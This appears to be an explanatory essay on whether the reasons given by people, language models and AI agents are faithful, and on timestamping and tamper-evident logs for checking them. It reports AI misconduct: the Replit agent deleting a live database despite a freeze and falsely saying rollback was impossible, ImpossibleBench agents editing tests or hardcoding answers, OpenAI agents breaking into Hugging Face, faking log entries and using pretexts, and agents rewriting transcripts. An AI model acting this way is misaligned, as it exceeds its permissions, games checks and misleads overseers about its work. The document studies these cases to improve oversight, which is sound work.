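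*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes between a chain of thought that rationalizes an answer the model would have given anyway and one that carries out computation the model needs. In the second case, the model can't easily leave the important steps out of the text. Emmons and colleagues found that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor unless they had substantial help.

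Cox and colleagues' results across tasks partly fit this explanation. Reasoning improved average accuracy by about ten percentage points on logical deduction, where the probe was weakest, and hardly at all on anachronisms. But it helped almost as much on the sports questions as on logical deduction, although the probe averaged 0.91 on them.

The pattern across models is different on logical deduction alone. The largest Gemma model gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and had the highest probe score, 0.88. The smallest Gemma model gained nothing and had the lowest score, 0.69. Its score may have been low because it was often close to guessing, since it was right only 62% of the time on a question with two options. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer.

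The researchers also tested one *reasoning model*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Developers train such models by rewarding them for correct answers after a long chain of thought, which favours reasoning that helps reach them. The probe was considerably weaker than in the other models except on anachronisms, where it still scored above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect on every task. The researchers suggest that reasoning models compute more of the answer in the text, but say their method of steering may not suit such models.

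This result is encouraging for anyone who relies on a reasoning model's chain of thought, but it comes from one model of modest size. Even if a model needs its written steps, they may leave out something else that influenced its answer. For example, a model could depend on every line of its arithmetic and still choose (A) over a close alternative because of an unmentioned pattern in the examples.

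### Explaining first or answering first

In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT had to give its verdict before its explanation. The explanation therefore can't have helped produce the verdict, though it could still have been accurate.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) separates these two points. An explanation has *causal* faithfulness if the answer depends on the written text, which is possible only if the text comes first. It has *explanatory* faithfulness if it correctly describes what produced the answer, whenever the model wrote it. The manager's late note may have explanatory faithfulness, but it cannot have causal faithfulness.

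They tested the second kind in 75 models, asking each model to explain before answering in some runs and after answering in others. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the word had evidently mattered, and the explanation should mention it. In one question, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the model had to judge whether she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the explanation mentioned the word.

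In another question, a man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to say whether the man was outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to about 94%. In its explanation, the model wrote only that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors.

A model could pass a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question, which would always include the word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations were more likely to mention words that changed the answer than words that didn't. By this standard, larger models in the same family generally gave more faithful explanations.

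The models also tended to be more confident when they explained first, giving the possible answers probabilities closer to 0 or 1. We would expect this if the models worked out the answer as they wrote their reasoning, but also if they wrote an argument for the answer they were already leaning towards and the argument then made that answer more likely.

Researchers can help separate these possibilities by asking a model the same question with and without written reasoning. The answer without reasoning provides a comparison that we never have for a single decision by the manager. If the two answers differ, the reasoning probably made a difference, although a model's answers can also vary from run to run. If they agree, the reasoning may have been unnecessary, or it may have led to the same conclusion by a different route.

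Inserting one word at a time also misses cases with more than one sufficient reason, like the two forces in *Price Waterhouse*. If the question already contains enough to determine the answer, adding another good reason won't change the answer, even if the model uses that reason. Siegel and colleagues also used common-sense questions, for which the most presentable reason is usually the real one. A model that had only learned to write what a person would say could score well on these questions, but might do much worse when its real reason was one people would disapprove of.

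### Predicting what the model will do next

Researchers outside the companies that build the largest reasoning models usually can't read those models' activations, so they have to study what the models write and do. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. The models often mentioned fewer than 20% of the hints they used. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that the newest models increasingly resist misleading hints, so such tests catch fewer failures even if explanations haven't improved.

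Their own test measures whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour in a similar case. For example, a model classifies a patient as having heart disease or not and generates an explanation. A second model, the predictor, is given this answer and a description of another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age or blood pressure. It predicts the first model's answer for that patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If the first model relied on blood pressure and its explanation includes this, the prediction should be more accurate with the explanation.

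They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, jobs, bank marketing and accidents involving self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors. (Four of these were also among the 18, so they sometimes had to predict their own answers.) The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

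(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them, so the explanations closed about 35% of the 27.5-point gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the lowest share, but a model with only 4 billion had the highest, and the large commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

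The first model answered each question separately, without seeing what it had written about the other, so its explanation of one answer couldn't influence the other. A manager who writes "five years in payroll", by contrast, may follow that rule in the next case because they wrote it down. The improvement therefore shows that the explanations contained information about how the models were already behaving.

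Some of the improvement came from reducing one kind of error. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected a small change in the question to change the answer. The two most accurate predictors made this mistake less often even without explanations. For them, explanations closed just under a quarter of the gap, compared with about a third for the other three.

Mayne and colleagues randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, but they report only the combined results, so their experiment doesn't show whether explaining first made the explanations more informative. The order of the visible reply may matter little for most of these models, because they produce a chain of thought before replying. Even a reply that opens with the answer may follow several hundred words of reasoning.

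For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers could compare the chain of thought with the explanation in the reply. The explanation helped the predictors more, although the model wrote it later. The chain of thought may have helped less because it was more than five times as long and the model hadn't been told to pick out the most important factors in it, so the result doesn't show that the chain of thought was less truthful. Similarly, the manager's one-line summary might be more useful to a colleague than a recording of everything the manager said aloud while reading the file.

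### Self-knowledge and misleading explanations

A plausible explanation might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations still helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap, while the substitutes closed 31.7%.

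This resembles the home-choice experiments by Morris and colleagues, in which outside observers guessed people's reasons fairly well but the people themselves did better. Most of what made the models' explanations useful was available to an outsider. The explanations may still have been largely accurate, since models that learn from similar text may well judge a patient in similar ways. The models' small advantage over outsiders suggests that a model has some information about itself that isn't evident from its answers. Part of that advantage could come from its chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one before replying, had an advantage too.

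Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the large commercial models mostly had rates between 6% and 9%. Some of these explanations may not have misled the predictors, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation.

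In one case that is hard to excuse, researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 whether a car with failed brakes should carry on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. Both chose to carry on, explaining that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the men and women, both models chose to swerve, again sparing the women.

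Explanations helped least on these car dilemmas, closing only 6% of the gap on average, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. For one Gemma model, they made predictions about the dilemmas considerably worse. But the researchers found little sign that models generally concealed the influence of race or sex. In the income questions, explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation was changed, while changes to race, sex and age made little difference. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts.

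Individual cases can be harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive. It gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education. The first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that mattered. The comparison can't show which, because the women differed in both. To find out, the researchers would have to change one detail at a time and run each version several times to rule out chance.

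## What does requiring an AI agent to state its reason before each action reveal?

An AI *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as commands or file edits and seeing their results. If an agent deletes a company's database, nobody can rerun the deletion with one detail changed, as researchers can when they ask a model a question. Afterwards, people can read the record of what the agent did and ask it why.

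### The Replit agent's apology

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. The agent wrote "I destroyed months of work in seconds" when Lemkin questioned it.

The agent admitted running a command without permission and, according to SFist (2025), ignoring an instruction to show all proposed changes first. Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent said it ran the command because it had seen an empty database, "panicked" and assumed the command would be safe. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, couldn't recover the data.

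Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but the agent's claim about recovery was false. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin thought the agent might have made the claim up or might not have known its options. Before the deletion, he had complained that it hid bugs behind invented data and gave false reports about a software test.

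The agent had no separate record of why it chose the earlier command. When it wrote that it had panicked, it composed that explanation from the text in front of it, which by then included Lemkin's accusation. Processing the same session again may repeat some of the computation that led to the command, so such an explanation can be right. But another model that had only read the transcript could have written much the same apology. Zhu and Wang (2026) warn in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* that current models can produce plausible reasons after the fact.

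An investigator could check part of the agent's story against the log. If a query returned nothing just before the deletion, the agent probably did respond to what looked like an empty database. The log could not confirm that the agent "panicked", and it may have used that word because people usually tell such stories that way.

We shouldn't believe the agent's explanation just because it makes the agent look bad, even though a person's explanation is more credible when it damages them. Tom's Hardware describes the agent making its long confession "when pushed", and it isn't clear that confessing harmed the agent. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, and that false answer made it look worse too.

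### A reason with every command

In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) require an agent to give its reason before it acts. The team, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, changed the *harness*, the software that carries out an agent's actions and records them. Their harness runs a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, only if the agent first declares the type of action and gives a reason of at least 20 characters.

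The agent has to choose from seven types. Three are for commands that should change nothing: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are for setting up, making a lasting change, undoing an earlier change and cleaning up temporary files.

Suppose an agent has to make a failing set of tests pass, and it proposes a command that puts a "#" at the start of line 22 of the test file. In the programming language Python, this makes the computer skip the line. The agent may be exploring what happens without that test, or it may be switching off a test that it can't pass. The command is identical in both cases. The harness handles it as follows:

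1. The agent submits the command, declares it to be an experiment that changes nothing, and gives a reason. The harness checks that the declaration is complete.
2. The harness runs the command.
3. It compares the files before and after, and finds that the test file has changed.
4. It records a contradiction, because a command of the declared type shouldn't change a file. It also records a warning about the editing operation in the command, and a flag because the test file is protected.
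5. It adds the declaration, the effects and these findings to a journal that the agent can't edit.

The contradiction proves that the declared type was false, but not that the agent meant to cheat, since it might have planned to restore the line after its experiment.

The harness ensures that the reason comes before the action, but not that it comes before the decision. If the model writes the command before the reason, it has already chosen the command by the time it explains the choice. If the reason came first, it could affect the command, though whether it did would be as uncertain as it is for a chain of thought.

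### Forty-nine runs that cheated

Bobadilla and colleagues tested the harness on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Each task asks for a function that follows a written description and passes some tests, but ImpossibleBench changes the tests so that they contradict the description. In half of the 206 tasks, one test expects a wrong value. In the other half, two tests expect different values for the same input. An agent should report the fault, but it can instead cheat by editing the tests or by writing code that returns the wrong value for just the input in the faulty test.

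Two models attempted every task, and 400 of the 412 runs finished. Two people then read the declared reasons in the 49 runs in which a model had cheated and judged whether any of those reasons stated the cheat. They didn't know which model had written the reasons or what the automatic check had found. They agreed on 46 runs before discussing the other three.

| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Both |
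|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs that cheated | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| A declared reason disclosed the cheat | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| The effects contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The agents were often remarkably open. One wrote that it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

Agents' own disclosures exposed nearly all the cheating that was found. The automatic check contradicted an agent's declared action type in three runs, but these were among the 44 in which the agent had disclosed the cheat anyway, so the check exposed no additional runs. One cause was a gap in the design. Agents mostly changed code with special file-editing tools, and the harness assigns the action type for those tools itself, so there is no declaration to contradict. In all 33 runs where an agent tailored its code to a faulty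 test, it used one of these tools.

Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a declared type for file edits as well. That would catch an agent that passes off an edit as an experiment, but it would miss most of these cheats, because the type doesn't include the action's purpose, which the agent gives only in the free-text reason. For example, an agent that writes false answers into a program is making a lasting change and can truthfully declare it as one.

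The five runs that escaped show that an agent can avoid being caught by leaving out very little. In three of them, it edited a test but wrote only about the problem, for example "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." That was true but didn't mention the edit it was about to make. A rule that flags every change to a test file would catch these three even if the agent gave no reason. In the other two runs, the agent also changed the program and gave only a general reason. One of these programs contained ready-made answers for three test inputs.

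For these two models, a journal without an admission was fairly good evidence that the model hadn't cheated. The models cheated in about 12% of all runs, but in only five (1.4%) of the 356 runs without a disclosed cheat. The two readers judged only runs with cheating, so we don't know how often the reasons given in a run without cheating would look like an admission.

The experiment also had no comparison group of agents working without declarations, so it can't show what effect the requirement had. Having to give a reason may have made the agents more candid or deterred some of them from cheating, or they may have written down only what they would have revealed anyway. Bobadilla and colleagues cite earlier research in which a monitoring model caught far more cheating by reading an agent's chain of thought than by reading its actions alone. A declared reason may therefore repeat much of what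 a chain of thought already contains, in a shorter and more convenient form.

These agents also had little reason to hide anything. Their initial instructions covered only how to use the harness, and the harness recorded contradictions without acting on them. Anyone can download the weights of both models, and neither model is among the strongest available. A more capable agent that expected someone to stop it might write "fix the calculation" for the same edit.

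The journals also provide some evidence about honest work. In 72 of its 197 runs, Qwen read the files, ran the tests and stopped without changing anything. After it edited a file or ran a shell command that it had declared to be a lasting change, its next action was a check or an experiment 73% of the time.

### Checking the claims and ignoring the motive

Zhu and Wang's system gives the model's own account of its reasons no authority. Before using a tool, an agent fills in a form stating, among other things, what the user asked for, what effect the action will have, how risky it is and which untrusted documents were involved. A server compares these entries with facts it holds independently, then allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. The agent can add a summary in its own words, but the server ignores it. Even a good explanation can't permit an action that the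 ordinary permissions forbid, but a false one can block an action they allow.

For quantities, the rule is:

amount in the actual command ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the user's request allows

Suppose a user asks for up to 100 customer records. If the agent claims 100 and its command requests 80, the claim passes. If it claims 100 but requests 500, the server refuses because the command exceeds the claim. If it claims 500 and requests 500, the claim is honest, but the server still refuses because the user asked for at most 100.

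Like Gascón's proposal to judge a justification by itself, this approach checks the facts in an explanation and leaves the motive aside.

Zhu and Wang first tried the system on 136 scenarios they had written themselves, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. The system let 60 of those 96 actions through when it accepted any non-empty reason, and none when it applied all its checks. The correct outcomes came from the same rules that the checker uses, so the test mainly shows that the software follows its rules.

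Four models also filled in the form for 12 made-up tasks, and the researchers counted how often the checker reached the outcome they had specified. They later ran the saved answers through a newer version of the checker.

| What the model had to do | Agreement in the original run | Agreement with the newer checker |
|---|---|---|
| Write an explanation | 71 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Revise it after feedback | 66 of 96 | 65 of 96 |
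| Repair an explanation that was faulty from the start | 19 of 32 | 17 of 32 |

These counts mostly measure whether a model can fill in the form. In the original run, two models got the specified outcome on all 24 first attempts. A third model got it on only seven, largely because it produced forms that the checker couldn't read. The fourth succeeded whenever it replied, but the service hosting it failed on eight of its first attempts. More of these service failures caused most of the drop after feedback. In 64 attempts at tasks where the action should have been refused, the checker never allowed it.

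In another test, 12 explanations truthfully described actions that served an attacker's goal instead of the user's request. The full system refused all 12, but simpler versions would have held them for review anyway because the actions were high-risk.

None of these tests carried out a real action, and the code and detailed data aren't public. Both researchers disclose that they belong to Accentrust, which has an interest in the software the system is designed to work with. Even if the system works as intended, it limits what an agent can do but doesn't explain why the agent attempted an action.

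### Working out a motive from the records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' motives on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Even if they could have, its answers would have had the same weakness as the Replit agent's apology. Instead, they used records from the incident, which included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

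Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the automatic scorer worked, more than by stealing the answers to the test. They had a language model label the motives that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in task solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

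At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of these motives, so ranking the motives is difficult. Wijk and colleagues say that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might read another agent's records to learn about the scorer. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the break-in would help, and joined it hoping to find something useful.

The agents' knowledge and beliefs at the time support the conclusion better than the labels do. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, so they had little reason to steal any. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief could still have motivated the agents.

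One leading agent also behaved as we would expect if its stated reason was genuine. The reason was that Hugging Face's systems might give it access to the programs used in the test. When other agents found no connection between the two, it seemed to stop pursuing this. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They were more confident that the agents knew the break-in was outside their task, because many had said so in their reasoning.

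In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries in the record of their actions, so that it showed a command or a result that wasn't the real one. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, but they might have missed better ones. A search for agents manipulating their written reasoning, which people usually trust less than a log of actions, found no cases.

The agents were less open in text meant for outsiders. One described a malicious code change as "isolated diagnostics", apparently to make it look harmless to people at Hugging Face. This description was a pretext, even though the agent wrote it before being challenged.

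A declared reason of the kind Bobadilla and colleagues require could be candid or guarded, depending on who the agent expects to read it and what happens next. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been unguarded in their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it. If a developer penalised agents for admitting to a cheat in their declared reasons, the agents might learn to cheat less, or only to stop admitting it.

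## How can anyone tell when an explanation was written?

An early date supports an explanation only if the date is right. The manager's Tuesday note is a file on the manager's own computer, and the textbook *Applied Cryptography* points out that changing a file's date stamp is trivial. A manager who writes the note after the complaint could set the clock back to Tuesday, save the file and set the clock forward again.

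### Drafts, emails and anachronisms

Investigators can look first for copies that the manager doesn't control. If the manager emailed the note to a colleague on Tuesday, the colleague has a copy and the mail server has a record of the delivery. The firm's nightly backup may also contain the file or show that it wasn't there on Tuesday night.

The note may also contain an anachronism, something its author couldn't have known or used on the stated date. A note can't date from Tuesday if it quotes a reference that arrived on Thursday, or uses a form that the personnel office introduced a month later. One anachronism is enough to show that the stated date is wrong, but a note without any may still have been written after its stated date, because a careful forger would avoid them.

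Computers also store *metadata* about a file, such as who created it and when. These times come from the computer's clock and can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, copying a file to a new computer may give it a new creation date. A series of saved drafts is harder to fake consistently, and may show that the stated reason changed from "poor references" to "too little experience". Dates kept by an outside repository are more reliable still, and they revealed the missing plan in the Protzko retraction.

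Scientists have long used laboratory notebooks to show when something was written. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how an inventor makes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, leaves no page blank and has a notary stamp the book regularly. This works because tampering with paper leaves marks and a second person sees the notebook. Tampering with a digital file need not leave any marks, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to date the text itself.

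### Sealing a note without showing it

The simplest method is to send a copy of the note to a service that records the date and keeps the copy. Haber and Stornetta call this a "digital safety-deposit box". Its drawbacks are that the service can read the note, has to store everything its customers send, may lose the copy, and could help a customer fake a date.

The manager can avoid the first two problems by sending a fingerprint of the note instead. A *hash function* produces this fingerprint by turning a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The number is easy to calculate, but nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same one. Sending the fingerprint is therefore a *commitment*, which fixes the content of the note without revealing it.

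As a toy example, suppose the manager's possible reasons are numbered 1 for experience, 2 for references and 3 for salary. The fingerprint is the remainder when the number's square is divided by 997. The three fingerprints are 1, 4 and 9, so a colleague who sees a 1 knows that the sealed reason is experience. A real hash function would scramble the numbers thoroughly, but the colleague could still calculate all three fingerprints and see which one matched.

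The manager prevents this by choosing a random number, such as 4827, and putting it in front of the reason, which gives 48271. The square of 48271 leaves a remainder of 741, so the manager publishes 741 and keeps 4827 secret. A colleague can't tell which reason 741 stands for, because each reason would produce 741 with some random number. To open the commitment later, the manager reveals "4827, experience", and anyone can repeat the calculation.

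The random number 58 followed by a 2 also gives 741, so the manager could claim to have sealed "references" all along. Matches like this are easy to find when there are fewer than a thousand possible fingerprints. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10<sup>77</sup>. With a real hash function, the random number also has to be long, because a computer could quickly try every four-digit number with all three reasons. *MemMark* (2026) describes a system that traces changes to an AI agent's long-term memory and includes such a random value in the commitment for each decision.

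### Adding a date that others can trust

A fingerprint has no date of its own. In 2001 Adams, Cain and colleagues, in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard way to add one, usually known as RFC 3161. It works like this:

1. The manager's software sends the note's fingerprint to a timestamping authority.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result digitally and sends it back. It never sees the note.
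3. The manager's software checks the fingerprint, the time and the signature, and keeps the certificate.
4. Anyone who later doubts the date can calculate the note's fingerprint again and compare it with the certificate.

A signature doesn't stop a dishonest timestamping service from signing a false date. Haber and Stornetta proposed including details of each request in the next customer's certificate. To backdate a note, the service would have to add the note's fingerprint to certificates that other people already hold. It can't postdate a note either, because a certificate with a future date would have to include details of requests that haven't arrived yet. A suspicious reader can check a date by asking the next customer for their certificate, then the customer after that.

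Haber and Stornetta admit that a timestamping service could still invent a chain of customers so long that a reader would give up checking it. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* also describes an attack on the scheme by people working together.

They also proposed a version with no central service, in which the note's fingerprint determines which users have to sign it. If one user in ten is dishonest and the note needs ten signatures, the manager would have to try about ten billion fingerprints to find one that selected only dishonest users.

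All these schemes show that a text existed by a certain time, but not how much earlier its author wrote it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) point out that a document can be proved to come *after* a given moment only if it contains something nobody could have predicted before then. The same method can prove the order of two documents without relying on a clock. If the manager prints the note's fingerprint at the bottom of the rejection letter, the note must have existed before the letter took its final form.

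### Chaining the entries

An employer can extend this idea to a whole log by including each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. Suppose the manager's log starts with the sealed note above, whose fingerprint is 741, and continues with rejections for references (2) and salary (3). In this toy calculation, each new entry is the previous fingerprint followed by the reason's number, so the second entry is 7412. The last column shows what happens if the manager later changes the first reason to "references".

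| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experience | 741 | 575 |
| 2. References | 53 | 59 |
| 3. Salary | 941 | 705 |

The manager has changed only the first entry, but all three fingerprints are different. If the manager leaves the old fingerprints in place, the first one no longer matches its entry. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a log for ordinary computers in which an auditor can also identify which entries before the alteration are still intact.

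But the manager could recalculate the whole chain and present a consistent log ending in 705. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a chained log for AI agents, notes that only a fingerprint stored elsewhere can expose a complete rewrite. The personnel office could detect this one only if it had written down the original fingerprint, 941, before the manager changed the log.

Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company add the fingerprint of every document to a daily log and timestamp the log each evening. If a document later disappeared, its fingerprint would still be in the log. The company would also have stamped everything before anyone knew which documents would be incriminating.

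| Method | What it shows | What the manager could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy lodged with a third party | The text existed by the recorded date | Persuade the third party to record a false date |
| Hash commitment | The text is the one the manager sealed | Refuse to open it |
| Trusted timestamp | A text with this fingerprint existed by a certain time | Write the note after deciding, or lodge rival notes |
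| Chained log whose latest fingerprint is also stored elsewhere | The entries up to that point are unchanged and in their original order | Leave something out, or enter something false |

None of these methods shows that the decision was still open or that the author was sincere.

### Opening one envelope out of five

A genuine timestamp can still mislead if a manager has written several notes. Suppose the manager seals five notes on Monday morning, each with a different reason, and gets a timestamp for each. After making the decision, the manager reveals the note that fits best and deletes the other four.

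In the earlier illustration, a reason that wasn't genuine had a 30% chance of fitting a decision the manager hadn't yet made. With five notes giving such reasons, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%, if the notes are independent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to at most 1.2 (1 / 0.83), and the probability that the reason is genuine falls from 75% to at most 55%. With ten notes, that probability is at most 51%.

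RFC 3161 forbids the authority to name the requester in the certificate. This protects customers' privacy, but it also makes this trick hard to detect, because nobody can tell from the certificates that one manager requested all five.

A public register can prevent the trick by listing every entry, who lodged it and which decision it concerns, while the notes themselves stay sealed. A reader who sees five entries for one applicant can ask the manager to open them all, and can ignore the note if the manager refuses. For this to work, the firm must also disregard notes lodged anywhere else, or the manager could lodge the other four with another service.

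*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives Certificate Transparency as an example of such a register. It is a public log of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and its operators can add entries but not remove them. A dishonest operator might show different versions of a list to different people, which Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner call equivocation in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Readers can catch this by comparing the latest fingerprints they have each received.

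### Deciding afterwards which contracts were hedges

Accountants have a rule against a similar kind of sorting. Suppose an airline expects to buy fuel in six months and buys a contract that pays out if the price rises. Normally the contract's gains and losses affect reported profit straight away, while the fuel's cost appears in the accounts later. *Hedge accounting* lets the airline report the two together.

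Suppose a company holds ten contracts, five of which have gained $1 million each and five of which have lost $1 million each. Overall it has made nothing. If it could decide at that point which contracts had been hedges, it could call the losing ones hedges to postpone their losses, book the gains as trading profit, and report a profit of $5 million.

The international accounting standard IFRS 9 prevents this by requiring a formal document when the hedge begins. The document must identify the contract, the item it protects, the risk, and how the company will assess whether the hedge works (Better Regulation, *Qualifying criteria for hedge accounting*, 2017). The company also can't leave out losing contracts, because they are in its books and an auditor can ask how it classified each one.

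The rule also excludes some honest companies. Ciferi, a vendor that writes for auditors, describes clients who enter a sensible contract and record it correctly but don't write the hedge document until two months later. They lose the special treatment even if the hedge was genuine, just as the *Chenery* rule excludes late reasons that may be true. The quoted rule doesn't require an outside timestamp, so an auditor still has to check when the company wrote the document.

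### Choosing a date after seeing the prices

Some American companies falsified the dates of stock option grants. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares traded at $20 on 8 June and $30 on 30 June, a board that grants options on 30 June but dates them 8 June gives the executive an extra $10 a share.

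In 2005, Erik Lie found evidence of this in share prices, which tended to fall before the grant date and rise immediately after it. Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues explain that researchers in this field compare actual grants with what they would expect if companies picked the days at random. Suppose a company makes six grants, each on the day with the lowest price in a month of 21 trading days. If it had picked the days at random, the odds against this would be about 86 million to one.

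Part of the pattern came from movements of the whole market, which executives could hardly have predicted. Knowing their own company's plans might have helped them time real grants well, but it would probably not explain that part. In a passage that Heron and Lie quote, Lie therefore concluded that unless executives could forecast the market, the official date "must have been set retroactively".

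From 29 August 2002, companies had to report these grants within two business days, which left them only two or three prices to choose from. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2007) found that the price pattern was much weaker after that date. The pattern disappeared for grants reported within one day, and for later reports it tended to grow with the delay.

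NCEO's *Twenty-Nine Percent of Companies May Have Backdated Options* summarizes an earlier estimate by the same researchers that about 23% of grants showed signs of manipulation before the new rule and 10% did afterwards. Among the later grants, the figure was 7.7% when companies met the filing deadline. These figures include grants made just before good news, a practice that prompt filing doesn't prevent.

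University of Michigan News' *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options* reports that between August 2002 and the end of 2004, nearly a quarter of executives missed the reporting deadline, and about 10% of all executives reported more than a month late. Companies that file promptly may also be more honest in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference between prompt and late filers to the deadline. The overall drop after August 2002 is better evidence that the deadline helped.

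Like the stocking experiment, the price pattern shows that something influenced many choices, but not which choices it influenced. A grant dated on the day of the month with the lowest share price may have been lucky. An investigator would still need emails or drafts to prove that a particular company backdated a particular grant.

### Who writes an agent's log?

An AI agent can often edit the record of what it did. On an ordinary computer, the core of the operating system writes the security log, but *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that agents' transcripts sit in files that their own tools can modify. Two of the three command-line agents it examined rewrote their transcripts in a "bypass mode", and all three accepted a forged record as a message from the user when they resumed a session.

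An agent also has no clock of its own and is given the date as text. A time it writes in its explanation is therefore weak evidence of when the explanation was written, and investigators need a time recorded by other software.

Few developers protect these records. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed made tampering detectable.

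Several recent systems use the methods described above. *Mandato* (2026) chains an agent's log and timestamps it periodically under RFC 3161. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine each batch of 100 entries into one fingerprint and publish it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, for $2.30 per 100,000 entries. In their tests, this exposed every edit, deletion and change of order. But someone who takes over the machine that writes the log can make new entries false from the start.

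Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this weakness. They gave an agent's harness a chained log, then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28, because nobody had altered the entries after the harness wrote them. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

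A record can omit an agent's first explanation without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection message. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records lacked calls that the model had made. The earliest reason in such a record might therefore be the second one the agent gave.

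Reading more carefully doesn't help much. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, the three AI models they used as readers flagged between 49% and 85% of the altered copies. The model that flagged 85% also flagged 42% of the genuine records. Human readers, by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the genuine ones.

### A second record

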